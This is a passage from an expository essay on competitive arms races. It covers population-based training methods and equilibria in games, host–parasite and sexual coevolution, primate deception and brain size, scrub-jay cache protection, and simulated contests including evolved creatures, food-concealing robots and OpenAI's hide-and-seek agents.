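In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with only rock. The best response is paper, so the algorithm adds it to their options. With rock and paper available, the equilibrium is to play paper, and the best response to that is scissors. With all three available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response gains anything against that mix, so the algorithm stops. It added the same moves in the same order as the agent that went in circles, but it kept the earlier moves, so it could mix all three.

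A game like poker has far too many strategies to list or search exactly. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) therefore replaced exact best responses with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Their method, policy-space response oracles, plays its existing policies against each other and records the average results in a table. It then uses the table to calculate a mixture of policies and trains a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture. The opponents don't learn during this training, so the new policy faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem.

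Several older methods differ from this one only in the weights of the mixture. If the latest policy has all the weight, we get the circling agent from rock-paper-scissors. Equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues point out that with equilibrium weights, the new policy never practises situations that no equilibrium strategy leads to, so they give every old policy at least a small chance of being the opponent.

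Balduzzi and colleagues compared such methods in Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player secretly divides coins among several areas and wins each area where they placed more than their opponent. With ten coins and three areas, self-play did worst when they judged it by its final agent. When they kept all the agents it had produced, it slightly outperformed both fictitious play and the equilibrium mixture. Much of self-play's weakness in Blotto therefore came from discarding old agents. In a second game, keeping the old agents narrowed the gap, but self-play still came last.

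The method that did best in both games trains each useful agent only against opponents that it already beats or ties with. This preserves variety in the population, because if an agent that plays rock trains to stop losing to paper, it becomes more like scissors.

Double oracle must finish in a finite game, because each round adds at least one new strategy. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, showed how long this can take. In one of their games, both players name a number up to some limit. The larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The best strategy is to name the largest number allowed. But if the current equilibrium is for both players to name 10, the best response is 11, since it wins 2 points and any larger number wins only 1.

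The algorithm therefore climbs one number at a time, and because the game contains no cycles, it only escalates. If players name their number as 20 binary digits, there are about a million numbers to climb through, although the game itself is small. Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice, tens or hundreds of rounds have been enough to reach strong play even in enormous games.

### The spinning top

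In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues asked why training methods with no general guarantee of success had worked in Go, StarCraft and other games that people play. They proposed that these games have a common shape. The strategies for a game are arranged by strength, with the strongest at the top, and the width at each height represents how much strategies of similar strength beat each other in cycles. The bottom is narrow because there are few ways to lose to everybody. The middle is wide because there are many styles of play, each with its own weaknesses. The shape narrows again near the top, where the result depends mostly on skill.

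To show how wide the middle can be, Czarnecki and colleagues looked at how much information players can exchange through their moves. They call a game $n$-bit communicative if each player can send the other $n$ bits while a win and a loss are both still possible. They proved that such a game contains a set of strategies that exactly reproduces any table of wins, draws and losses among $2^n$ players (rounded down to a whole number), provided that $j$ loses to $i$ whenever $i$ beats $j$.

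The proof assigns every strategy a number, which the strategy encodes in its opening moves. Both players can then identify each other's strategies and look up the result in the table. Every result is still possible at that point, so they play on to produce the listed one, with the loser cooperating. To create a cycle, the table has each strategy beat all those with lower numbers, except that number 1 beats the last.

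In Go, each player can encode its strategy by filling the 180 points in one half of the board in any order. There are more than $2^{1000}$ possible orders, and either player can still lose on purpose by resigning, so Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits of communication, enough to produce any pattern of wins and losses among 47 strategies. The theorem gives only a minimum cycle length. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, allows no communication because the first move decides the game, yet it has a cycle of three strategies.

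No sensible player would use strategies like these, which lose on purpose by prior arrangement. The theorem proves that huge cycles exist, but it doesn't prove that training would run into them or that the top narrows. However, Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm may find strategies no human would try if it only has to beat a particular set of opponents.

Their result on population size assumes a tidier game, in which strategies fall into layers and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Suppose one layer is rock-paper-scissors. A learner that only has to beat its latest copy can circle within that layer forever. If it has to beat both rock and paper, no strategy in the layer is enough, because rock loses to paper, paper only draws with itself, and scissors lose to rock, so the next strategy must come from a higher layer.

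In general, progress is guaranteed if each new strategy beats the whole population and the population is at least as large as its best member's layer. If the whole population is still below the widest layer, it must be as large as that layer. A program that first learns by imitating good human players may start above the widest layer and so need fewer opponents. The StarCraft league combined such a start with agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. The theorem helps explain why populations work, but engineers can't use it to choose a population size because nobody can measure the widest layer without searching the entire game.

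Czarnecki and colleagues tested this picture on nine games: Go and Quoridor, each on two small boards, Hex on a small board, tic-tac-toe, a version of tic-tac-toe in which making a line loses, Connect Four, and StarCraft II. For each board game, they collected about 1,000 agents by running standard search programs at different strengths, including some that tried to lose. They then found the equilibrium among all the agents, set aside the agents it used as the top cluster, and repeated the process with the rest. A large cluster means a lot of cycling at that level.

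All nine games had their largest clusters in the middle. The StarCraft result is the least convincing because its 900 agents came from the league itself, where later agents had trained to beat earlier ones. That training would probably make the early agents look weak.

The next experiment trained populations of different sizes by repeatedly replacing the oldest agent with one that beat the population on average. Small populations went in circles. Above a certain size, which varied by game, nearly all populations reached the strongest agent.

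The spinning-top shape did not appear in Blotto or in Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card poker. In Blotto the clusters kept growing with strength, because a strong player has to be unpredictable about where the coins go. Czarnecki and colleagues regard both as games made for study rather than for fun, but players also hide something from each other in both. StarCraft II has hidden information too and did show the shape, though only among the league's own agents, so it is unclear whether clusters shrink among the strongest players in games of bluffing.

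Human games give some independent support. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, used more than a billion records of online chess and found the most cycling at middle ratings, around where most players are. They suggest that cycling keeps players from improving there, although the overlap alone doesn't establish that. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, found the same pattern in over 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. They also trained one program with a population and another by self-play in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. Opponents trained to beat each program won 8.41 percent of games against the population-trained one and 25.53 percent against the self-play one. Cycling evidently can matter even in games where both players see the whole board.

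### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy protects whoever uses it. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' mixtures of actions, and let $x^\top A y$ be what the first player gains on average from the second. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

$$\max_x \min_y x^\top A y = \min_y \max_x x^\top A y = v,$$

where $v$ is called the value of the game. The left side is the most the first player can be sure of getting against the worst possible opponent. An equilibrium strategy secures exactly that. At equilibrium the opponent can't gain by switching, and since one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent who can't gain can't do any harm either.

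This protection also doesn't guarantee winning against weak opponents. Choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability earns an average of 0 against every opponent, including one who always plays rock. Lanctot and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in a six-card poker game. Agents trained by a neural version of fictitious play came closer to equilibrium, while those trained with policy-space response oracles won more from weak opponents.

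A zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but this does no harm. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, gives a game in which the first player chooses between two actions and gains the following amounts:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1/4 \\ 0 & 1 & 1/4 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the first player uses the top row with probability $p$, the three columns give payoffs of $p$, $1-p$ and $1/4$. Any $p$ from $1/4$ to $3/4$ therefore guarantees at least $1/4$. Moon proved that in some games with a range of equilibria like this, fictitious play gets ever closer to the range as a whole but never settles on one equilibrium.

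The protection fails in mixed-motive games, because an opponent can lower a player's score without changing their own. In McNally and colleagues' snowdrift game, two players who each cooperate with probability $1/4$ are in equilibrium and earn 2.75 points on average. If one switches to always defecting, that player still earns $\tfrac14 \times 8 + \tfrac34 \times 1 = 2.75$. The other earns only $\tfrac14 \times 2 + \tfrac34 \times 1 = 1.25$, despite keeping to the equilibrium strategy.

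The snowdrift game also has two equilibria in which one driver shovels and the other waits. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other shovels. If both play the strategy from the equilibrium they prefer, their strategies belong to different equilibria, so nobody shovels and each gets 1 point, the worst result in the game.

Having more than two players causes the same trouble, even in a zero-sum game. Facebook AI gives the example of the Lemonade Stand game, in which every player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and players who each work out a different one are unlikely to end up evenly spaced. Any two-player mixed-motive game also becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who makes no moves and loses whatever the other two gain. An equilibrium protects only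 against one player changing strategy at a time, so two players who change together may be able to gain at a third's expense, like monkeys in an alliance.

Equilibrium strategies may still work well without a guarantee. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018) describe an agent that used an exact equilibrium strategy in a three-player game with hidden information and beat a variety of realistic opponents. This result covers only one game and those opponents, and a different group might have played in a way that hurt the agent.

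Learners may also fail to reach any equilibrium. In the 1960s, Lloyd Shapley gave an example of a non-zero-sum game in which fictitious play never reaches one. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved that for some games no learning dynamics can always converge to equilibrium, but their proof relied on games with coincidences in the payoffs. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, showed that suitable dynamics exist for all games without such coincidences. They also give evidence that computing these dynamics is intractable, meaning that the computation would become infeasible as games get larger. If so, we can't count on either natural selection or a training procedure to find an equilibrium in a large mixed-motive game.

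When self-play finds an equilibrium, every copy of the agent has learned the same one, so the copies play well together. Players the agent didn't train with may have learned a different one, as researchers discovered when they put self-trained agents among human players in the board game Diplomacy.

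## Evidence from animals

The clearest evidence on whether rivals escalate or cycle comes from organisms that researchers can freeze, revive and test against living ones. This can't be done with monkeys, so biologists who study social rivalry compare living species or watch what individual animals learn from dealing with each other.

### Hosts and parasites from different times

If hosts and parasites adapt to each other at about the same pace, the parasites keep infecting roughly the same share of hosts, and an observer sees little change. Koskella and Parr (2015), in *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*, explain that time-shift experiments can reveal this adaptation by pairing hosts with parasites from different dates. Researchers must be able to revive the organisms, and Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella (2015), in *Understanding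 the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales*, mention frozen samples and natural stores of seeds, eggs or spores as sources.

Bacteria and phages (viruses that infect bacteria) suit the method because they survive freezing and reproduce quickly. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* (Dennehy, 2012) reviews the laboratory results, including the race between the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and one of its phages, which escalated and then switched to cycling. Buckling and Rainey found that during the escalation, the bacteria evolved to resist a wider range of phages, and the phages evolved to infect a wider range of bacteria. Hall and colleagues later found that both abilities levelled off at intermediate values. The likely reason is loss of fitness rather than a lack of useful mutations, since some populations contained bacteria that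 resisted every phage or phages that infected every bacterium.

Laboratory conditions can hide such losses of fitness. The plant bacterium *Pseudomonas phaseolicola* becomes resistant to one phage by losing the hair-like pili that the phage attaches to. It grows just as well without them in a flask, but in the wild it uses them to cling to leaves. An arms race may therefore go further in the laboratory than it would in the wild.

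Whether a race escalates also depends on how infection works. In the gene-for-gene model, a host resists a parasite by recognising a particular product of the parasite's genes. A parasite that stops making this product can infect that host as well as the ones it could infect before. Newer parasites can therefore infect more hosts than older ones, until the loss of fitness becomes too great. In the matching-alleles model, a parasite can infect only hosts whose genes match its own, so it has to give up one type of host to infect another. The type it gives up then becomes common again. The two models resemble transitive and cyclic games respectively, and a real pair of species may combine them. Dennehy cites an analysis of 37 experiments which found that generalist phages could infect most of the hosts that specialised phages could, as the gene-for-gene model predicts.

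Some bacteria and phages hardly engage in an arms race. In many early experiments the bacteria became resistant while the phages survived in small numbers. Dennehy thinks this happened more likely because some susceptible bacteria were sheltering in films on the vessel walls than because the two sides were evenly matched. When Schrag and Mittler prevented these films from forming, the phages died out. A bacterium can become resistant by losing or altering the structure that a phage binds to, whereas the phage has to gain a new ability. Lenski and Levin estimated that in one small vessel a suitable phage mutant would take more than seven years to appear. Yet Marston and colleagues saw a marine bacterium and its phage go through at least four rounds of adaptation and counter-adaptation in six months.

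Field results are harder to interpret. Koskella and Parr collected leaves from eight horse chestnut trees in an Oxfordshire park once a month from June to September 2011. They tested 768 bacterial colonies from the September leaves against phages from every tree and every month. The bacteria resisted phages from any earlier month better than September's, regardless of which tree the phages came from. That looks like escalation, but a previous study of phages from the same trees found a pattern closer to cycling. Those phages were better at infecting bacteria from the recent past than bacteria from earlier in the season, and they had this advantage only on their own tree.

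The two sides of one contest may therefore follow different patterns. Alternatively, the mix of bacteria on the leaves may have changed. The leaves held several kinds, and resistance would also rise if more resistant kinds replaced others, even if none of them evolved.

All of these experiments concern hosts and parasites, not social life. A phage has no allies, and it cannot remember which bacterium cheated it.

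### Males and females of one species

Conflict between the sexes is a little closer to social rivalry, since both sides belong to one species and share a gene pool. *The evolution of sex peptide* recounts how biologists, who used to see mating as largely harmonious, came to recognise that the evolutionary interests of two mates diverge unless the mates are genetically identical. A male fruit fly gains if a female uses his sperm instead of a rival's, even if the way he achieves this shortens her life.

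In 1996 the biologist William Rice tested what happens when only males can adapt. He used genetic constructs to make males pass their major chromosomes intact to their sons and never to their daughters. Each generation of males mated with females from a separate stock that was not evolving in response to them. Within a few dozen generations, the males had become better at fathering offspring with these females, and their seminal fluid had become more toxic. The females mated again more often and died sooner. The males improved quickly against a fixed target, like a policy that trains against opponents that have stopped learning.

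The result suggests that females normally hold males back by evolving defences. However, *Reproductive Behaviour Evolves Rapidly When Intralocus Sexual Conflict Is Removed* points out that Rice's procedure removes two kinds of conflict at once. Some genes benefit a male but harm a daughter who inherits them, and selection on daughters usually keeps such genes rare. In Rice's flies, daughters never inherited these genes. Some of the males' improvement may therefore have come from the absence of this selection, and not because females weren't evolving defences.

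Rostant, Mason and colleagues (2020) found, in *Resource‐dependent evolution of female resistance responses to sexual conflict*, that in populations with plenty of food, female fruit flies that evolved under high sexual conflict became more resistant to the harm of constant exposure to males. The two experiments make a good case for an arms race within a species. However, the male traits involved are seminal fluid and persistence, and neither experiment measured whether the flies became more intelligent.

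### Deception and cooperation in primates

Biologists studying social cunning have had to rely on what field researchers happened to see. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten surveyed experts on many kinds of primate and catalogued the known records of tactical deception. In 2004 Byrne and Nadia Corp compared the catalogue with brain measurements. After correcting for how much researchers had observed each species, they found that species with a larger neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, deceived more often. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect.

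McNally and Jackson then asked whether cooperation might matter more, as their model of deceivers among cooperators predicted. They extended the catalogue with newer reports and gave each of 24 species a score from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for other individuals' young. Their regression predicted the logarithm of the deception rate plus one from this score, from the neocortex ratio (the size of the neocortex divided by that of the rest of the brain) and from the number of papers on the species. It also allowed for the fact that closely related species tend to be alike. The estimates were as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

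| Predictor | Free-ranging animals only | Captive animals included |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperativeness | 0.96 (0.34), p = 0.010 | 0.72 (0.23), p = 0.005 |
| Neocortex ratio | 0.83 (0.63), p = 0.20 | −0.04 (0.43), p = 0.93 |

If the logarithms are natural, an estimate of 0.96 means that each extra form of cooperation multiplies (deception rate + 1) by $e^{0.96}$, or about 2.6. Neocortex ratio had no significant effect in either analysis, and replacing it with neocortex volume made little difference.

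With only 24 species, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of neocortex ratio in free-ranging animals runs from about −0.5 to 2.1. A large effect is still possible, so this result doesn't refute Byrne and Corp. Cooperativeness predicts deception in these data, but whether neocortex size improves the prediction is uncertain.

The larger problem is that nearly all the records are anecdotes. An observer who expects cunning may see it in a coincidence, and journals may prefer striking cases. McNally and Jackson got similar results from Byrne and Whiten's original catalogue alone, which reduces the concern about journals but not about observers. Their cooperation score is also crude, because a species that shares food once a year gets the same point as one that shares daily. Cooperative animals may also spend more time together, giving observers more chances to see deception. McNally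 and Jackson describe the comparison as initial support for their hypothesis, not an authoritative test, and add that deliberate deception is probably very rare outside our own species.

### Brain size, diet and social life

Brain size is easier to measure than deception, because researchers can fill a skull with beads and measure the beads' volume. But they disagree about what the measurements show. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared 144 primate species and concluded that diet predicts brain size while social life does not. One explanation is that fruit is patchy and ripens at different times, so fruit-eaters have more to remember than leaf-eaters.

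Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, object to the usual statistical method, which assumes that a species' brain adapts instantly to its present way of life. A monkey whose ancestors took up leaf-eating recently may still have a fruit-eater's brain. Their own model lets the brain lag behind:

$$dy = -\alpha\,(y-\theta)\,dt + b\,dx + \sigma\,dB$$

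Here $y$ is the logarithm of brain size and $\theta$ is its best value for the species' diet and social life. $y$ moves towards $\theta$ at a speed set by $\alpha$, covering half the distance in $\ln 2/\alpha$. It also changes with the logarithm of body mass, $x$, and randomly, through $dB$.

Across 128 primate species, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. One of the largest increases came with a change from females living apart within one male's range to groups where both sexes have several mates. If each arrangement lasted for all 73 million years of the primate family tree, primates that don't live mainly on leaves would have brains three times as large in these groups as in the first arrangement. Eating mainly leaves would nearly halve brain size in such groups over the same period.

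The social estimate, 1.11 on the logarithmic scale with a standard error of 0.27, is firmer than the estimate for the change to leaves, which is −0.67 with a standard error of 0.54. But the fitted half-life is about 190 million years, far longer than primates have existed, so the threefold difference is an extrapolation. The change in mating system also coincides with a jump in brain size among the common ancestors of monkeys and apes, so anything else that changed around that time could be responsible. Doubling group size, the usual measure of social complexity, reduced brain size by 2.7 percent.

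Grabowski and colleagues also doubt that finding fruit made brains grow. Their results fit better with brains shrinking in leaf-eaters, perhaps because a large digestive system leaves less energy for the brain. In that case, diet limits how large an animal's brain can be but does not explain what the brain is for.

Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, think much of the disagreement arises because studies measure different things. They reviewed 44 published analyses. Measures of social life were linked to neocortex ratio in all six analyses that tested this, and to absolute brain size in three of four. They were linked to relative brain size, which corrects for body size, in only seven of fifteen. A leafy diet was linked to small relative brain size in six of seven. Shultz and Dunbar argue that absolute size and neocortex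 ratio indicate how much information a brain can process, while relative size indicates how much brain the body can support.

The review also calls DeCasien's diet data problematic because the categories are inconsistent and disagree with other published sources. The review's own method is open to bias because researchers may leave negative results unpublished, and many of the 44 analyses reuse the same brains. Dunbar is also the leading proponent of the social brain hypothesis, which the review supports.

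Other comparisons give the social explanation mixed support. Chambers, Heldstab and O’Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found effects of both diet and sociality on brain size in 83 primate species, but no effect of sociality in 85 carnivores, where home range mattered most. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested the behaviour of 96 animals instead of measuring brains. Animals from species that live in larger groups did better on a social task but not on a nonsocial one, as a social explanation predicts, although the study compared only six species.

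Even a firm link between social life and brain size would not show that outwitting rivals caused larger brains to evolve. Shultz and Dunbar stress keeping a group together, such as by agreeing on where to go. They also found that deception tends to occur in the same species as tool use, innovation, social learning and coalitions, which suggests general flexibility more than a special talent for deception. Shared care of young belonged to a separate cluster of behaviours, so the link between cooperation and deception that McNally and Jackson found may depend more on coalitions than on shared care.

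### Scrub-jays that steal

Comparisons between species provide little evidence of how an individual learns to deal with its rivals. Western scrub-jays, North American members of the crow family, hide food and steal what other jays have hidden. In 2001 Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton published an experiment on 21 hand-raised jays with different experience of theft. Seven had watched other jays hide food and then stolen it. Seven had stolen food that they had heard, but not seen, another jay hide. The last seven had watched but never had a chance to steal.

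Each jay hid worms in a tray of sand, either in view of a jay in the next cage or with the view blocked. Three hours later it got the tray back in private, along with a new tray. It could eat the worms it recovered or hide them again. The jays hid the following shares of their recovered worms again:

| Earlier experience | After being watched | After hiding in private |
|---|---|---|
| Watched and stole (tested twice) | 44% and 28% | 6% and 8% |
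| Stole without watching | 44% | 9% |
| Watched only | 10% | 6% |

After being watched, the jays that had stolen mostly chose new hiding places where the onlooker would not know to search. In another test, jays from the group that had both watched and stolen hid food in two trays in quick succession, one in view of another jay and one in private. They later moved food mainly from the tray the other jay had seen.

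The jays that had only watched saw plenty of food being hidden but rarely protected their own. This is some of the best animal evidence that taking part in a contest can teach something that observing it does not. However, the groups were small, and the statistical tests compared each group's behaviour in watched and private sessions without comparing the groups with each other. The jays' histories also came from an earlier experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

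Emery and Clayton suggested that a jay uses its own experience as a thief to anticipate what the onlooker will do. Penn and Povinelli proposed instead that jays learn a rule to move food if another bird was watching. *After 150 years of watching* notes that both explanations depend on much the same experience and differ mainly over what happens in the jay's mind.

van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, tried to do without both. They programmed a virtual bird that becomes stressed when another bird watches it or when it fails to find food, and that hides more food when stressed. The virtual bird behaves as follows:

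1. While another bird watches, it keeps moving its food from place to place.
2. It therefore remembers hiding food in many places that are now empty.
3. When it searches later in private, it often finds nothing and becomes stressed again.
4. The stress makes it hide food again, although it has no memory of being watched.

The simulated birds moved more food after being watched, as real birds did, though the only rule they had supposedly learned was to hide food far from onlookers. Only jays that have stolen food move their own. Van der Vaart and colleagues suggest this is because an onlooker in another cage is not normally a threat, and only a jay that has stolen from another bird's tray has learned that people move trays between cages.

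If the model is right, any source of stress should make jays hide more food. Thom and Clayton tested this with eight jays in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress* (2013). Each jay hid peanuts in a tray, and the experimenters secretly removed them all. Later the jay got 40 new peanuts, along with either the robbed tray or one in which it had never had food to hide. The jays hid about the same number of peanuts in both cases, but they had evidently noticed the theft, because they put a smaller share of the new peanuts in a robbed tray than in one that had never held food.

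In a separate test, the jays hid marked peanut halves in a single tray, some while another jay watched and some in private. They later moved more of the halves that the other jay had seen them hide. Stress from failed searches should have affected neighbouring peanuts equally, so the model does not easily explain this result either.

The stress explanation is therefore weaker, but Thom and Clayton did not rule it out. They tested one of the model's four predictions, and they measured how much new food the jays hid after a theft, not how often they moved food they had already hidden. Stress might increase only how often they move food. Thom and Clayton also could not determine from their experiments whether the jays were following a learned rule or thinking about what the onlooker knew.

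Later work on a related species gives some reason to prefer simpler explanations. In *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021), including Clayton, tested whether Eurasian jays respond to what another jay can see and what it wants to eat. Zeiträg and Jacobs (2021), in *The elusive perspective of a food thief*, report that the jays took neither into account when hiding food. Scrub-jays may differ, but researchers can no longer assume that a jay that protects its food well must be inferring what its rival can see or wants to eat.

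Experience seems to shape these tactics in other members of the crow family too. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, July 2026) reviewed 47 studies of how young crows, jays and their relatives develop. In the months after young ravens leave the nest, experience influences where they hide food when another raven is nearby and how they defend it. But few studies have followed how young birds' food-hiding develops in social settings, and it is still unclear which encounters they learn from when they begin to guard against thieves.

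## Simulated arms races: evolved robots, hide-and-seek and competing programs

Biologists can rarely watch a social arms race from its beginning, but computer scientists can start one in a simulation, save every competitor, and run it again from a different starting point. They have done this with virtual creatures, robots, game-playing agents and small computer programs, and the competitors developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had programmed. It is harder to tell whether the later competitors were better in general, and whether they learned anything about their rivals or only about their environment.

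### Creatures that fought over a cube

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that competed for a cube. A creature's genes determined both its body, built from jointed blocks, and the network that moved the joints. Two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube, in a simulated world with gravity and friction, and eight seconds later the program measured how far each was from it. If the distances were $d_1$ and $d_2$, the first creature's fitness was

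$$f_1 = 1 + \frac{d_2 - d_1}{d_1 + d_2},$$

and the second's was the same with the distances swapped. A creature that ended 1 unit from the cube while its opponent was 3 units away scored 1.5, and the opponent scored 0.5. It therefore paid to keep the opponent away as well as to get close.

A typical population had 300 creatures, and the best fifth survived each generation and bred. Sims got the most interesting results when two species evolved side by side and every creature faced the best member of the other species from the previous generation. Some creatures crawled or rolled to the cube, and a few walked. Others pushed the opponent away or covered the cube to keep the opponent from getting near. The other species overcame some of these counter-strategies within a few generations by making a small adjustment. Other counter-strategies defeated the original strategy for good, and the losing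 species regained the lead only if it found a new strategy. In some runs the lead switched many times, while in others one species stayed ahead throughout.

Most of the creatures moved the same way whatever their opponent did. Only a few adapted during a contest, for example by using light sensors to follow the cube when it moved. Sims suspected that a species could adapt over generations more easily than it could evolve individuals that could adapt. He suggested that facing many different species might favor adaptable individuals more.

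The fitness scores in such a contest can't show whether the creatures are improving, because the two scores always average 1, however skilled the creatures are. If a species scores 1.2 in both generation 20 and generation 80, it may have improved a great deal alongside its rival, or neither species may have changed.

### Testing against saved ancestors

Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, who were evolving simulated pursuers and evaders, proposed a way round this problem in 1995. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) describes how the researcher saves the best individual from each generation on both sides. After the run, each saved pursuer plays the saved evaders from its own generation and all earlier ones. The best pursuer of generation 5, for example, plays the best evaders of generations 0 to 5. The researcher plots the results on a grid, shading each square by the size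 of the win. Biologists do the same time-shift experiment with frozen bacteria, but a simulation keeps perfect copies of everything.

If both sides improve steadily, each individual beats older opponents by larger margins, and the shading changes smoothly from one corner of the grid. If they cycle regularly, an individual beats its most recent opponents but loses to slightly older ones, and the grid shows diagonal bands.

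Published grids seldom look like either of these. Of the 22 that Cartlidge and Bullock found in the literature, eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular patchwork they call tartan. None had regular bands. The blocks of a tartan grid come from periods when neither side changes. Suppose the best players of two populations both play rock from generation 50. One population switches to paper in generation 55, and the other switches to scissors in generation 60. Every pairing of these rock players has the same result, so the grid has a uniform rectangle five generations wide and ten long.

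Some researchers had read tartan grids as evidence of cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock tested this reading with rock-paper-scissors, where they knew what to expect. They evolved two populations of 20 players, whose genes gave the probability of each move. In the simplest version, the populations completed a cycle about every 40 generations, and the bands were clear once image processing had removed the noise. But when the cycles were irregular, the grid looked like tartan, and random drift could produce the same pattern. So a tartan grid doesn't show whether populations keep rediscovering old strategies or are drifting at random.

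Simione and Nolfi (2019) add that even a smooth grid is limited evidence of progress, because playing saved ancestors tests only historical progress, which is improvement against ancient competitors. They distinguish this from local progress, against current competitors, and global progress, against new ones. A chess program that has learned to refute every opening its ancestors played may still lose to an opening that none of them tried.

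By their account, no competitive evolution experiment up to 2019 had shown long-term global progress, and most often similar strategies kept disappearing and returning in a cycle. They may overstate how much cycling there was, since they cite a 1998 study by Nolfi and Floreano whose tartan grids are among those that Cartlidge and Bullock consider ambiguous. Either way, a series of clever counter-strategies is weak evidence of general improvement.

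### Robots that stopped giving away the food

Sims's creatures had little to hide from one another, but a competitor's ordinary behaviour can give useful information to its rivals. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied the effects of this in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*.

Groups of ten simulated robots moved around a square arena three metres across, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range, from the colour of the paper on the floor. It gained a point for each unit of time it spent near the food and lost a point for each unit near the poison. It could also turn on a blue light that the other robots could see. The simulation closely followed the physics of a real robot, and 33 genes determined how each robot's sensors controlled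 its movements and its light.

The population had 100 groups of robots. In each generation, the 20 percent of robots with the best individual scores bred, and their offspring went into new groups at random, so kinship did not favor helping others in the same group. Mitri and colleagues ran the experiment 20 times, each for 500 generations.

In the first experiment, the robots couldn't control their lights, which flashed at random half the time. As the robots evolved to find the food and stay there, more of them gathered around it, so more blue light came from that direction. After about nine generations, robots had evolved to move towards blue light, which had become a cue even though no robot was signalling.

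This was bad for the robots that had already found the food, because only eight of the ten could fit around it and they sometimes pushed each other away. In the second experiment, Mitri and colleagues therefore let the use of the light evolve too. The light again became more informative until about generation 16. Then robots evolved to use it less, especially near the food, and the information it carried fell sharply over the next 30 generations. From generation 52 on, robots were much less likely to light up near food than near poison.

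Not all the robots stopped lighting up near food, however. In the last ten generations, 61.5 percent never used their light there, but 11.2 percent had it on there more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weaker selection. Once blue light carried less information, robots evolved to respond to it less. A robot that lit up near food then attracted fewer rivals and lost fewer points, so selection against the habit weakened. Eventually mutation restored the habit about as fast as selection removed it.

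To check the role of mutation, the researchers repeated the experiment with a mutation rate 100 times lower in the second half of the run. Robots used their lights near the food 8 percent of the time instead of 12 percent. But the light remained just as informative overall, because more robots reached the food and their occasional flashes still showed where it was.

The robots adapted to how their rivals used information, which is closer to life in a troop of monkeys than fighting over a cube is. Keeping the light off is ordinary behaviour elsewhere in the arena, but near the food it hides the food's location from other robots. This concealment is related to tactical deception but milder, and it doesn't require any idea of what another robot knows. A gene that connects the floor sensor to the light is enough. The experiment also shows that an arms race can stall with neither side winning.

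### The rules of hide-and-seek

The best-known simulated arms race used reinforcement learning instead of evolution, at a far larger scale. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents could move, turn, grab an object in front of them, and lock an object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

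A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96 steps, called the preparation phase, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. At every step after that, each hider gained 1 point if all the hiders were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The only other scoring rule was a 10-point penalty for going too far outside the play area. Agents got nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

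The reward went to the whole team, so a hider that was out of sight still lost points if its partner was standing in the open. Teammates therefore had identical interests, which were directly opposed to the other team's. Alliances among real monkeys mix shared and conflicting interests, since an ally in a fight may be a rival for food an hour later.

All agents on both teams used the same neural network as their policy, but each ran its own copy with its own memory. An agent's only inputs were which team each agent belonged to, the objects and agents in its line of sight within a 135-degree cone, and 30 distance readings from around its body. When training improved the network's hiding, the seekers got the same new weights. This is self-play in a strict sense, although the two sides had different tasks. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own network instead, the same strategies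 appeared but took more games.

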